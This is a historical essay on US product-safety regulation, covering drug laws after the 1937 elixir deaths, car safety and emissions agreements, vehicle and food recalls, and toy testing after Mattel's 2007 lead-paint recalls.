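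The disaster clearly changed the content of the law. Cavers called it "directly responsible" for the new-drug section. Earlier versions would have let the government seize a dangerous drug, but none would have made the company prove the drug was safe before selling it. He thought the deaths might well have happened even under one of these versions. The drafters of 1933 had avoided a general licensing system because they considered it politically hopeless and perhaps unworkable. Within weeks of the deaths, Copeland introduced a bill requiring an official finding on the safety of each new drug.

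It is harder to show that the disaster saved the bill from failure. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the law's passage. But the dispute over advertising, which had defeated the bill in 1936, continued into 1938. It was settled that March for reasons unrelated to the elixir, which removed a major obstacle. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on pesticide residues, then won a provision that made it easier to challenge regulations in court. The Secretary of Agriculture said keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with that provision. The House passed the bill with the provision anyway on 1 June, more than seven months after the deaths became public, and only a later compromise softened the provision.

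The public was not following the bill closely either. Cavers found that the New York Times had apparently put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the press's silence largely on the belief that the bill threatened advertising revenue. Readers did learn about the deaths. Maisie Nidiffer, whose six-year-old daughter Joan had died, wrote to ask Roosevelt to prevent the sale of such drugs, and many newspapers printed the photograph of Joan she enclosed. Gaw notes that the Secretary of Agriculture included both in an official report, in which he presented the deaths as avoidable and argued for a new law.

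Earlier drug deaths had not had this effect. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded the public in 1937 that dinitrophenol, a drug sold some years before, was still killing and blinding people. The elixir deaths were easier to blame on a single product. They also came when a bill was already before Congress and officials knew what they wanted to add to it.

Some law would probably have passed without the disaster. Cavers wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt" it, though he admitted to being a biased judge. The industries had the power to defeat the bill, but in his view they held back because a victory might have lost them their customers' goodwill and would only have led to another campaign. They sought a weak law instead. The deaths probably did more to strengthen the Act than to ensure its passage.

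### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A second disaster led to the 1962 amendments. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept it off the American market. As a graduate student in 1937, she had helped with the animal experiments that confirmed the solvent in Massengill's elixir was the poison.

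Again, a bill was already pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had been arguing for tighter drug regulation, and thalidomide helped him win a unanimous vote in both chambers. *New Rules for New Drugs* explains that the amendments replaced notification with approval, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time. It also observes that the response went far beyond the case that provoked it. Thalidomide had raised a question of safety, which the 1938 Act already covered, but Congress also required proof of effectiveness.

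## Car safety before the 1966 law

Congress tightened the rules for medicines in 1962 but still left the design of new cars to carmakers. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*, a history of the Senate investigation that preceded the 1966 law, notes that federal safety rules already covered trains, aircraft and ships. The states were responsible for car safety, and more than half of them had no vehicle inspection law. Carmakers argued that drivers and roads caused accidents, and the states largely accepted this. A company could decide whether to crash-test a model, what to do about the results and which safety features to offer.

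### Crash research from outside the industry

Much of the early knowledge about crash injuries came from aviation. Hugh DeHaven, who started a crash-injury programme at Cornell University in 1940, studied people who had survived plane crashes and falls from great heights. He concluded that a vehicle should hold its occupants in place, the way packaging holds fragile goods.

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, describes how this work spread to cars. In 1951 the insurer Liberty Mutual and the seat belt maker Hickok asked Cornell to find out how people got hurt in car crashes. Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police had already begun collecting this information for fatal accidents. Cornell added non-fatal injuries and extended the work to selected counties in three states. For sixty days, patrolmen and doctors there filled out long forms about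 every wreck.

The results came out in December 1954. Cornell estimated that 20% of crash victims suffered injuries because they flew out of the car, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Many motorists believed instead that being thrown clear would save them. Cornell recommended that cars have seat belts and safer door latches.

In June 1954 the American Medical Association asked carmakers to consider fitting seat belts in every car, and the American College of Surgeons made a similar appeal in February 1955. The Association's Journal gave it leverage over drug companies, but it had no such leverage over carmakers. By November 1955 one of the Association's delegates was proposing a federal law instead.

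### Ford's 1956 safety package

The two largest carmakers responded to the research in opposite ways. Ford ran its own crash tests in the early 1950s. According to Ford, its engineers towed one car into another in a demonstration and recorded the impact with sensors and high-speed film. Two early crash-test dummies, FERD 1 and FERD 2, were on board.

Ford advertised its 1956 models with a set of features called Lifeguard, which included stronger door locks, a steering wheel with a recessed hub, padded dashboards and mirrors that broke away on impact. Seat belts were a $9 option, according to *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's note on the sales brochure. The push came from inside the company, with support from Robert McNamara, a vice-president, and Alex Haynes, the chief safety engineer.

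General Motors (GM) disputed the value of seat belts and tried to discourage their adoption. Ronan names GM's engineering vice-president, C. A. Chayne, as one of the two people mainly responsible for that policy.

Ford soon gave up the campaign, and many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The sales figures do not clearly support that conclusion. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, far more than the company had expected. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* reports that Ford neither gained nor lost sales against its main rival, Chevrolet, in 1956 and the following years. A manager who cared only about sales therefore had little reason to continue the campaign.

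Ronan argues that Ford's retreat from its safety campaign delayed action on car safety for almost a decade. He also thinks it may have helped bring about regulation, since Ford had the money to correct the public's misconceptions about seat belts and small belt suppliers did not. The agency that later regulated carmakers commissioned his study and had an interest in that conclusion. But even at the height of the campaign, six out of seven buyers went without belts, so selling safety as an option protected only the people who chose it.

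Outside researchers went further than any carmaker. In 1957 Cornell and Liberty Mutual rebuilt a Ford Fairlane with more than 60 protective features, including doors that latched in three places and a bumper that wrapped around the whole car. The concept car showed what carmakers could do, but they were not required to adopt any of its features.

### How belts became standard equipment

Engineers also wrote voluntary standards for car parts, mainly through the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body that included many of the car companies' own engineers. These standards could make parts more reliable, but they did not oblige companies to fit those parts. Standards for seat belts came late. When Colorado's doctors called for belts in 1953, they had to borrow the federal specification for aircraft, and Ronan lists the lack of consistent standards among the obstacles to belts in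 1955. The Society appointed a seat-belt committee that year and had published a standard by the early 1960s. There was still no voluntary standard in 1972 for a car's handling, the subject of the most famous safety dispute of the 1960s.

Most American makers fitted front lap belts as standard from the 1964 models, by which time they were under pressure from the states. Wisconsin required front belts in new cars from the 1962 models, and many other states passed laws requiring belts or anchor points for them. In 1964 Congress also ordered safety standards for the cars that federal agencies bought, so makers had to meet them to sell to those agencies.

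Carmakers therefore introduced the 1956 safety package largely on their own initiative, and some of the demand for optional belts came from buyers. Government pressure played a much larger part in making belts standard equipment.

### The smog agreement

Air pollution was harder to reduce through voluntary action, because the person who paid for a cleaner car got almost none of the benefit. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist in California, showed that sunlight turned petrol vapours and other exhaust gases into the smog over Los Angeles. A GM research manager wrote that exhaust controls could not be justified "on a business basis", and that only a law requiring them offered any hope of a return.

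The makers decided to work on the problem together through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99% of American vehicles. In 1955 they signed an agreement to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. If one company bought a patent for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to share the cost.

The companies had a respectable case for sharing what they knew, but doing so removed the reward for being first. A Chrysler vice-president said in 1955 that sharing could sometimes solve a public problem faster, and the federal government encouraged the companies to cooperate. Justice Department staff explained the problem in a confidential memo, which a congressman later published in the Congressional Record (1971). A company that invented a better device would have to give it to its rivals, and one that fell behind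 would lose nothing. Outside inventors effectively had only one buyer. The chairman of the automakers' smog committee had repeatedly said that no company should gain a competitive advantage from solving the problem.

Members also agreed to announce and adopt any device at the same time. *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's chronology of early emissions rules, gives the dates of their main commitments and of the pressure they faced. The crankcase system in the table was a cheap device that fed leaking fuel vapour back into the engine.

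| Announcement | What the makers promised | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 1959 | Crankcase systems on 1961 cars sold in California | California was days away from announcing exhaust limits |
| December 1961 | Crankcase systems nationwide on 1963 models | The federal health secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, had threatened to seek a law |
| March 1964 | Exhaust controls in California from the 1967 models | California was close to approving devices, which would make controls compulsory |
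| August 1964 | Exhaust controls on most 1966 cars sold in California | California had approved four devices from outside companies |

The threat of regulation affected the timing. An American Motors research director wrote privately that the 1959 announcement might "possibly slow down any regulatory action". In March 1964 an official of the carmakers' association described its aim as "holding the line" until the 1967 models. When California's approvals triggered its law that June, the makers found they could fit controls to most cars a year earlier. They used their own systems and adopted none of the four outside devices.

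The nationwide promise did not hold completely either. During the 1964 model year, Ford removed the crankcase system from most of its cars, except in states that required it by law.

In 1962 Chrysler announced that it would test a set of engine adjustments, the Cleaner Air Package, on production cars in California. Other makers complained privately that it was breaking the policy of moving together. Los Angeles County, which ran 4,000 vehicles, then declared that it would buy only Chryslers with the package, and Ford soon began fitting exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to the county. One customer's demand had revived the competition that the agreement suppressed. The concern with voluntary agreements is usually that some companies will stay out and do less than the members, but this one covered nearly the whole industry, and its members put pressure on the company that was doing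 more.

### The lawsuit and its outcome

Justice Department staff recommended criminal charges against the association and the four biggest carmakers: GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. A grand jury heard evidence for eighteen months but issued no indictment. Its foreman later said he thought the jury would have indicted if the department had asked, according to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*.

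In January 1969 the department instead filed a civil suit, accusing the makers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls and of agreeing to delay the nationwide introduction of the crankcase system by a year. The makers denied it. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

The two sides settled that autumn. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the federal court in Los Angeles approved the settlement over the objections of states and cities that wanted a trial. The makers admitted nothing and paid no damages, but accepted restrictions on how they could cooperate. A revised version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), allowed lawful joint research, banned agreements to delay devices and was due to expire after five years. It also required the makers to give anyone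 a royalty-free license to the patents from the old agreement.

Many states and cities then sued for themselves, and some asked the court to make the makers fit pollution controls to older cars at their own expense. Judge Manuel Real dismissed 34 of these cases in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). He called the makers' joint efforts "less than spectacular" but held that antitrust law existed to protect competition and could not be used to clean the air. He assumed, without ruling on it, that the makers had agreed to delay. He also wrote that the patent agreement was not illegal in itself.

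The government never proved its case in court, but the makers' own papers are strong evidence that they coordinated their dates and tried to postpone California's requirement. It is less certain how much sooner cleaner cars would have appeared without the agreement. By GM's own reasoning, even a company acting alone would have had little commercial reason to fit exhaust controls until a government or a large customer demanded them.

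### How the makers lost the argument in 1966

The 1966 car law followed decades of road deaths rather than a single disaster like the elixir deaths of 1937. Car accidents killed about 49,000 people in 1965 alone. The death rate per mile had risen in the early 1960s, while carmakers' profits were growing.

Ribicoff, who had threatened carmakers over crankcase systems in 1961, was by now a senator. In March 1965 he opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety, which ran for a year. The senators questioned 46 witnesses and obtained a list of 426 campaigns to repair cars already sold. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, advised the subcommittee without pay while he finished a book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of resisting safer designs. Its best-known target was the Corvair, a small GM car with its engine in the back.

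*Unsafe at Any Speed* attracted little attention when it appeared in November 1965. In March 1966 the GM executive James Roche admitted to a Senate subcommittee that the company had hired private detectives to follow the book's author, Ralph Nader. Roche apologised, and the book became a best-seller. The episode damaged GM's credibility just as the company was asking Congress to trust the industry.

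President Johnson had proposed a bill that month that would have allowed the government to set safety standards but not required it to. Ribicoff wanted compulsory standards with firm dates. The industry opposed this tougher version, according to a University of Delaware account of the bill's passage. Time reported that the makers kept insisting they could regulate themselves and changed their position only after "finding that they were fighting a losing battle". They then said they supported the law, provided the government was "reasonable" about the standards. No one in either chamber voted against the bill, and Johnson signed it on 9 September.

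A 1989 history of car safety, summarised by NCJRS (1989), a US government reference service, attributes the carmakers' defeat partly to corporate incompetence. The four big makers had little presence in Washington or experience of politics. This explains why they lost so heavily, but they also had a weak record to defend. Ten years before the defeat, Ford had shown that it could build safer cars and sell belts to a sizeable minority of buyers, but the industry did not follow this up until governments intervened.

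### What the 1966 Act required

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act ordered the Secretary of Commerce to issue initial safety standards by 31 January 1967 and revised ones a year later. The standards had to be practicable, objective and relevant to safety. The Act made it illegal to sell a new car that did not meet them. Federal inspectors could enter factories, and makers had to tell owners about safety defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces the Act.

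Under the Act, a maker certifies that its own cars meet the standards and can sell them without government approval. The government can test cars afterwards and penalise a maker whose certificate is false. The lack of pre-market approval made the Act weaker in this respect than the 1962 drug amendments. Companies still did the testing, but they could no longer choose the minimum result.

The law and its early standards led to shoulder and lap belts, safer door latches, protective dashboards, dual braking systems and steering columns that collapsed in a crash. Several of these resembled features Ford had offered in 1956.

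Congress also wanted to go beyond existing technology. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) explains that Congress expected the new agency to make companies develop safety equipment they would not otherwise have pursued, and to put safety ahead of cost. Congress wanted people who could not afford optional extras to have the same protection as those who could.

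### The government's tests of the Corvair

The usual account is that Nader exposed a uniquely dangerous car, GM's Corvair, and Congress acted. The government later tested whether the Corvair was uniquely dangerous. In 1970 Nader wrote to the transport secretary about GM's internal test reports on the car, and NHTSA reviewed the company's documents and ran its own trials in Texas the following year. It compared a 1963 Corvair with five other cars: a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a later Corvair and two imports with rear engines, a Volkswagen and a Renault.

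Critics of the Corvair argued that it switched from understeer to oversteer in a hard turn, and that drivers used to ordinary cars would react wrongly. As the sideways force on a car grows, an understeering car drifts wide and the driver has to steer more. An oversteering car turns more tightly than the driver intended, so the driver has to steer less.

NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) confirmed the car's switch from understeer to oversteer but concluded that it did not make loss of control abnormally likely. The switch happened in turns with a sideways acceleration of 0.4 to 0.5 times that of gravity, which the agency believed only very skilled drivers would attempt. The limited accident data suggested that the Corvair rolled over about as often as other light American cars, and the agency judged its handling at least as good as that of some contemporaries.

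Three independent engineers reviewed the investigation, which makes it more credible than an in-house study alone, but it still had weaknesses. NHTSA steered the cars with automatic controls so that it could repeat each manoeuvre exactly, but nobody had yet shown that these tests matched real driving. NHTSA also refused a request from Nader's side for independent observers, and it relied on GM research for the claim that drivers avoid turns as hard as those in the tests, even in an emergency. A separate study of 10,290 turns found a peak of only 0.26 g, but it covered normal driving, not emergencies.

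The study undermines the claim that the Corvair was exceptionally dangerous, though being no worse than "some" cars of the early 1960s is a modest standard. According to Time, by September 1966 GM had won three lawsuits over the car's design and lost one, while 17 had been dismissed or settled and 133 were pending. The case for the Act rested more firmly on research such as Cornell's, which had found dangers common to most cars, and did not depend on any of these lawsuits.

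### How many deaths the law prevented

Death rates fell dramatically after 1966, and the law is usually credited with saving millions of lives. But Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA's own research suggests much of the fall would have happened anyway, for reasons other than safety technology. They also argue that most of the agency's later standards required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planned to install.

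On the other side, the Levin Center repeats Clarence Ditlow's estimate of 3.5 million lives saved, but that figure depends on the assumption that the death rate would not have fallen anyway. A better argument is that the early standards put protective features into every new car, including those of buyers who would never have paid extra for them. Mashaw and Harfst's criticism applies mostly to later rules, and they think that letting the industry set the timetable for airbags may well have led to deaths. They also doubt that voluntary commitments could fully replace binding standards.

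Seat belts do not protect people who refuse to wear them. From 1974 many new cars would not start until the occupants had buckled up. Safety campaigners estimated that this could save ten thousand lives a year, but drivers hated it and Congress banned the requirement within months. Motorists began to wear belts in large numbers only after states made it compulsory. The 1966 Act very probably saved lives, but the fall in deaths does not show how many.

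The agency also found it hard to write ambitious rules. In its first decade it lost six of the ten court cases over its standards, partly because judges wanted evidence that a technology worked on the road before carmakers had to build it. Courts were much more supportive when it ordered companies to deal with defects in cars they had already sold, and by the mid-1980s recalls had become its main work.

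## Recalls left to the manufacturer

The 1966 Act let carmakers sell new models without government approval, so cars with dangerous faults could still reach the road, and recalls were the remaining safeguard. Much the same was true of most food, which companies could sell without showing anyone a test result. Recalls also show how companies behave when the decision is theirs. A company that chooses to recall a product is responding to a problem at its own expense, often before most customers have noticed anything wrong.

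### The campaign lists of 1966

Before the Act, carmakers decided for themselves which faults to repair and whom to tell. They usually told their dealers, but Time reported in April 1966 that dealers could be "casual" about telling customers, although some of the faults were serious. On several 1965 Chrysler models, for instance, a hard turn could snap a weld in the steering.

Senator Ribicoff asked the carmakers for all their messages to dealers about defects since 1960, and they agreed. Time put the total since the 1960 model year at 426 recalls, which the industry preferred to call "campaigns". Ford had run 184 of them, covering 2.1 million vehicles. The details are in a 153-page appendix to the U.S. Senate's *Federal role in traffic safety* (1965), the published record of Ribicoff's hearings.

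Ford accounted for about 43% of the campaigns, but this does not prove that it built the worst cars. A company that looked harder for faults, or opened a separate campaign for each small one, would also account for a large share. Ford's campaigns averaged about 11,400 vehicles, while a single GM recall that spring covered 1.5 million.

GM found that slush could freeze the accelerator in place on long drives through wet snow. It had only five reports of this, but decided to fit a splash plate to every car for a total of $3 million. Chrysler called in 16,700 cars to find about 250 faulty wheels. Manufacturers did sometimes act on thin evidence and pay for the work, though GM announced its recall while the Senate was debating a safety law.

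The totals count the cars that companies wanted to repair and don't show how many owners brought them in. At separate hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee, a Ford vice-president proposed that the industry police its own safety through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman, but the senators were not persuaded.

### Owner notification in 1966 and free repair in 1974

Under the 1966 Act, a carmaker that found a safety defect had to write by certified mail to the car's first buyer and to any later owner who had taken over the warranty. The government could also declare a defect and require the carmaker to send the letters. But the Act let the carmaker decide who paid for the repair.

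The Senate tried to change this in 1969 by passing a free-repair rule, but negotiators dropped it in talks with the House. In return, the industry gave an assurance that makers would pay to fix all safety defects, whether or not the law required it. The Senate Commerce Committee described the attempt in a 1973 report, now in the same archive file as the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974).

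The committee thought the industry had generally kept this promise, but it named two companies that had not. In November 1971 NHTSA declared that the heaters in 1960 to 1968 Corvairs could leak poisonous fumes into the passenger compartment. GM notified the owners of 680,000 cars but left them to pay $150 to $200 each for the repair, with no assurance that it would last.

GM's mechanics had received a warning about fumes months earlier, in March 1971. Chevrolet Service News' *Corvair Diagnosis Check List* (1971) showed them how to trace smells in the passenger compartment and noted that some possible sources could give off carbon monoxide. The checklist does not prove that GM already considered the heater defective, but, as in the early 1960s, information about a possible danger reached dealers well before it reached owners.

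The other company, Volkswagen, refused in November 1972 to pay for repairs to the windscreen wipers on about 3.7 million cars. The wipers could fail without warning when a screw worked loose. Volkswagen wrote to every owner it knew of, but had the names of only 220,000, or about 6%.

Cost probably explains much of the difference between GM's two decisions. The splash plate had cost the company $2 a car. Fixing every heater at the prices GM quoted to Corvair owners would have cost between $102 million and $136 million, although GM might have done the work for less. The 1969 promise was kept for most defects but not for the heater, which was expensive to fix and in a model GM no longer made.

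Making owners pay greatly reduced the number who brought their cars in. NHTSA's figures showed that about 75% of notified owners had their cars inspected, and repaired if necessary, when the manufacturer paid. For the Corvair heater, where owners had to pay, the figure was 7.6%. At those rates, free repair would have brought in about 510,000 of the 680,000 cars instead of 52,000. This comparison overstates the effect of price, because some of the Corvairs were ten years old and their owners may not have thought them worth repairing, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by age alone.

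In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law requiring manufacturers to repair safety defects for free. The Senate committee's version of the bill also required manufacturers to search state registration records for later owners, and to replace the car or refund its depreciated price if they could not repair it. It exempted cars first sold more than eight years before the government's notice. That limit would have excluded the oldest Corvairs and a large share of the Volkswagens.

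The two broken promises covered about 4.4 million vehicles. Manufacturers had recalled more than 36 million since 1966, so the industry's record was fairly good for a voluntary system. Congress passed a law anyway, because other companies' good conduct did not help an owner with a dangerous heater.

### Food recalls before 2011

The government had less power over food recalls than over car recalls. Until 2011 the FDA could ask a company to recall contaminated food but generally could not order it to, though Congress had made an exception for infant formula in a separate 1980 law. If a company refused a recall request, the agency could ask a court for permission to seize the food.

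Companies seldom refused to recall food, as far as officials knew. GAO's *Food Safety* (2000), a review by the audit office of Congress, counted 3,248 FDA food recalls between fiscal years 1986 and 1999. Officials could remember only nine cases in which a company had delayed or failed to start one. That would be a failure rate of under 0.3%, but nobody measured compliance systematically. Companies did not have to tell the FDA about a recall, and a company that kept quiet about contaminated food would not have appeared in the count.

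Starting a recall promptly also did not guarantee that companies would get the food back. GAO's 2004 report *Food Safety* calculated that companies recovered about 36% of the food in recalls the FDA oversaw in 2003. By comparison, searchers recovered almost 98% of Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. People eat most food soon after they buy it, so a low figure is not surprising, but officials also told GAO that some companies were slow to say where they had shipped the food or supplied inaccurate customer lists.

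GAO noted that a company selling a dangerous household product had to report it promptly to the Consumer Product Safety Commission or risk a penalty of up to $1.65 million. The FDA could not penalise a company for recalling food slowly. GAO proposed that Congress consider requiring food companies to report unsafe products and allowing food regulators to order recalls.

### The Peanut Corporation of America

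When salmonella began spreading through peanut products in 2008, Congress had not yet given the FDA the power to order their recall. The source was the Peanut Corporation of America, which had plants in Georgia and Texas. It sold peanut butter and peanut paste to other companies, which used them in crackers, ice cream and many other foods.

The company did test for salmonella. KQED's *Peanut exec gets 28 years in prison for deadly salmonella outbreak* reports that when a test came back positive, executives sometimes retested the batch and sold it if the second result was clean. Bacteria can be unevenly spread through a batch, so a clean second sample does not rule out contamination. On another occasion, the company's president, Stewart Parnell, replied "Just ship it" when he learned that a shipment was waiting for its salmonella results.

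According to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, the peanut company shipped contaminated products before test results arrived and falsified results to deceive its customers. Buyers who asked for proof of safety could therefore receive a worthless document.

Health officials identified 714 cases of illness in 46 states, and the contamination may have contributed to nine deaths. *FDA's Food Advisory and Recall Process Needs Strengthening* (GAO, 2012) reports that more than 200 companies recalled over 3,900 products. Most of them had only bought an ingredient. Under the law at the time, each company could have declined the FDA's request for a recall.

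A jury convicted Parnell in 2014 on 71 counts, including conspiracy, wire fraud and obstruction of justice, according to the ABA Journal's *Peanut executive avoids maximum 803-year sentence in food-safety case*. A judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison the following year. Bloomberg Law's *Peanut Corp. Chief Gets 28 Years for Salmonella Outbreak* (2015) reports that his brother Michael, a food broker, received 20 years, and that the jury found the quality assurance manager, Mary Wilkerson, guilty of obstruction.

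Selling contaminated food was already illegal, so a missing rule doesn't fully explain the case. Unlike Massengill, which had never tested its elixir for toxicity, the Peanut Corporation tested for the right hazard and found it. More testing would not have protected anyone while Parnell controlled the results and could sell a batch that had failed. Requiring the company to send positive results to the FDA might have helped, though a company willing to falsify certificates for its customers might have deceived the government too. Fraud on this scale is also unusual, so the case cannot show how often more ordinary companies withheld bad results.

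### The power to order a recall

The FDA could already order recalls of infant formula, and the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 let it order recalls of other foods too. The agency must find a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or breaks certain other rules, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company does not, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food, and can require the recall after offering the company a hearing within two days.

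The FDA has rarely used its power to order food recalls. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (April 2026) counts a single order in fifteen years, for kratom, a herbal product, from Triangle Pharmanaturals. Kaur and Ellison (2018), in *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*, explain that several of the company's products had tested positive for salmonella and it had not responded to a request for a voluntary recall. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) counts three uses, apparently because it includes two cases in which the company gave in after the FDA sent the formal letter that precedes an order.

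Letters the FDA sent to two companies in 2013 are the best evidence that its new power to order recalls works without an order. The agency gave Kasel, a maker of pet treats, two business days to say whether it would recall them, and Food Safety Magazine reports that the company "capitulated". Later that year the agency was investigating liver disease among people who had taken OxyElite Pro, a USPlabs dietary supplement. FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015) gives the dates. A warning letter on 11 October told USPlabs to stop distributing the product or face enforcement. A second letter on 6 November mentioned the recall power, and the company announced a recall three days later. The second letter also contained stronger medical evidence, so the threat of an order may not have been the only reason for the recall.

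Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA at the time of the kratom order, said the agency seldom needed its power to order recalls because most companies cooperated quickly. GAO heard much the same about other countries, according to The Tan Sheet's *Threat Of Mandatory Recall A Deterrent, GAO Says In Food Safety Study*. On this view, a major reason companies agree to voluntary recalls may be that they would be ordered to recall the product if they refused.

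The argument is plausible, but the small number of orders is weak evidence for it. Companies had nearly always cooperated before 2011 too, if the officials remembered correctly. The FDA may have issued few orders because the threat works, because companies would have acted anyway, or because it is reluctant to use its power.

There is some evidence that manufacturers are reluctant to recall products. A government inspector general examined 30 food recalls from 2012 to 2015, and Insurance Journal (2016) reported that in two of them companies took 165 and 81 days to recall everything affected after the FDA learned of the problem. The FDA then changed its procedures. But in early 2026 Raw Farm, a California dairy, refused for several weeks to recall raw cheddar that investigators had connected to an E. coli outbreak. *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the company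 cited 14,000 negative results from its own laboratory. It eventually recalled the cheese "under protest". The FDA never ordered the recall and did not explain why.

The FDA has reason to be cautious. In 2008 investigators first blamed a salmonella outbreak on tomatoes, and the agency warned the public about them before tracing the bacteria to peppers. An industry representative estimated that tomato growers and shippers lost $145 million.

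Such doubts are weaker when the company's own tests have found the contamination. California Dairies restarted a milk powder plant in August 2025, four days after a fire set off the sprinklers, without cleaning some of the equipment that touched the powder. It later detected salmonella in 10 lots. *California Dairies turns down three FDA requests for wider milk powder recall* (Pilet, 2026) reports that the FDA asked for a broad recall twice in January and again in March. The company started a narrower one on 20 April. In a warning letter in late July, the FDA said that some of the affected powder had still not been recalled.

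## Toy testing before and after 2008

In 2008, Congress required independent testing of toys before sale, whereas the food recall power it gave the FDA in 2011 applies to products already on sale. Congress also made the toy industry's voluntary standard mandatory, so toys are an unusually clear example of how a voluntary system became a mandatory one.

### The system before 2008

The Toy Industry Association, a trade group for toy makers, led the writing of a voluntary toy safety standard in 1976. ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards, issued a revised version in 1986. The standard, ASTM F963, covers hazards such as sharp points, small parts, flammability and heavy metals in paint. Laboratories also simulate the rough handling toys get from children.

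In 1981 Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and makers were likely to comply substantially. From 1990 to 2006 the CPSC helped complete 352 voluntary standards and issued 36 mandatory ones, according to industry testimony in *Enhancing the Safety of Our Toys* (2008), the Senate Committee on Appropriations' record of two hearings in 2007.

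Voluntary standards were usually quicker to write than mandatory rules. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012) cites a mandatory rule on cigarette lighters that took ten years, and a possible rule on furniture fires that the commission had been considering since 1972. Companies also had reasons to follow voluntary standards, because some retailers demanded proof of compliance and a maker that ignored a standard had a weaker defence if an injured customer sued.

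Industry and consumer groups told GAO that compliance was generally high, reaching 90% for some standards, but they did not track it. The CPSC had run no formal programme to check compliance since 2002. Experts thought compliance was lower for goods that were cheap, made overseas or produced by many different makers. Many toys fit those descriptions, and Chinese factories made 70 to 80% of the toys sold in the United States.

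From 1978, federal law banned toys with more than 0.06% lead by weight in their paint, because lead can damage children's brains even at low levels. But makers did not have to send each toy to an independent laboratory before selling it, and the CPSC mostly acted after a dangerous product had reached people's homes. The agency's staff also shrank from 786 when it opened in 1974 to 401 in 2007.

### Magnets and painted trains

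In June 2007 the Toy Industry Association's president, Carter Keithley, told a Senate hearing that makers tested their toys and that major retailers repeated the tests. When Senator Richard Durbin asked how Thomas the Tank Engine trains, part of a recall of 1.5 million toys, could have reached shops with lead paint on them, Keithley said he could not explain it.

Durbin also asked about Magnetix, a building toy whose small, powerful magnets could fall out. If a child swallowed two, the magnets could attract each other through the intestinal walls and tear holes in them. The CPSC learned in May 2005 that a five-year-old had needed surgery. A 20-month-old boy, Kenneth Sweet, died that November, and the first recall came in March 2006. Keithley said he didn't believe anyone had foreseen that children would swallow the magnets.

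The toy standard had no adequate test for loose magnets until ASTM revised it in 2007, about 14 months after work on the revision began. Better compliance with the old version would not have removed the danger. The limit on lead, however, was nearly thirty years old, and a laboratory could easily have measured the lead in paint, but someone had to test the right toy and act on the result.

### How Mattel's checks failed

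Mattel, then the world's largest toy maker, announced three large recalls in five weeks. On 2 August 2007, its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled about 967,000 toys, including Sesame Street and Dora the Explorer characters (CPSC, *Fisher-Price Recalls Licensed Character Toys Due To Lead Poisoning Hazard*, 2007). On 14 August, Mattel recalled 19 million products worldwide for lead paint or small magnets, according to Claims Journal (2007). On 4 September, it recalled about 675,000 Barbie accessories (CPSC, *Mattel Recalls Various Barbie Accessory Toys*, 2007).

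The problem was magnets, not lead paint, in nearly 18 million of the more than 21 million toys. CPSC's *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009) says that between July 2006 and August 2007 the two companies imported up to 2 million toys, across about 95 models, that exceeded the lead limit.

Mattel had more control over production than many of its rivals. It owned the factories that made about half of its Chinese output, and it required suppliers to use certified paint. According to the Sun Journal, Mattel had mainly tested materials, while factories tested samples of the finished toys. This arrangement could miss problems if a supplier bought different paint or gave the work to someone else.

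Times Higher Education's *Mattel Recalls 800,000 Lead-Tainted Toys* reports that Holder Plastic, which made the Barbie accessories, hired two other firms to paint miniature pets and furniture, and that both used uncertified paint. Some of Mattel's trusted suppliers had also switched to cheaper paint that was not on the approved list. In an article summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Mattel's head of operations denied that the company had pressed suppliers to cut costs, and said it was willing to pay for certified paint.

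A European retailer found the lead on some of the Fisher-Price toys in early July, and on 6 July Mattel stopped work at the factory that had made them. Until that summer, neither company had recalled a toy for lead paint, according to The Washington Times (2007). Toys with lead paint had already been entering the country for a year, so the lack of earlier recalls did not show that the paint was safe.

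Mattel then required factories to test every batch before releasing it to stores, and made more unannounced checks on suppliers. Reliable Plant's *Mattel's top exec testifies at House hearing on toy safety* describes a new three-stage check for lead paint during production. Testing finished batches addressed the earlier gap because it could catch bad paint no matter who had applied it.

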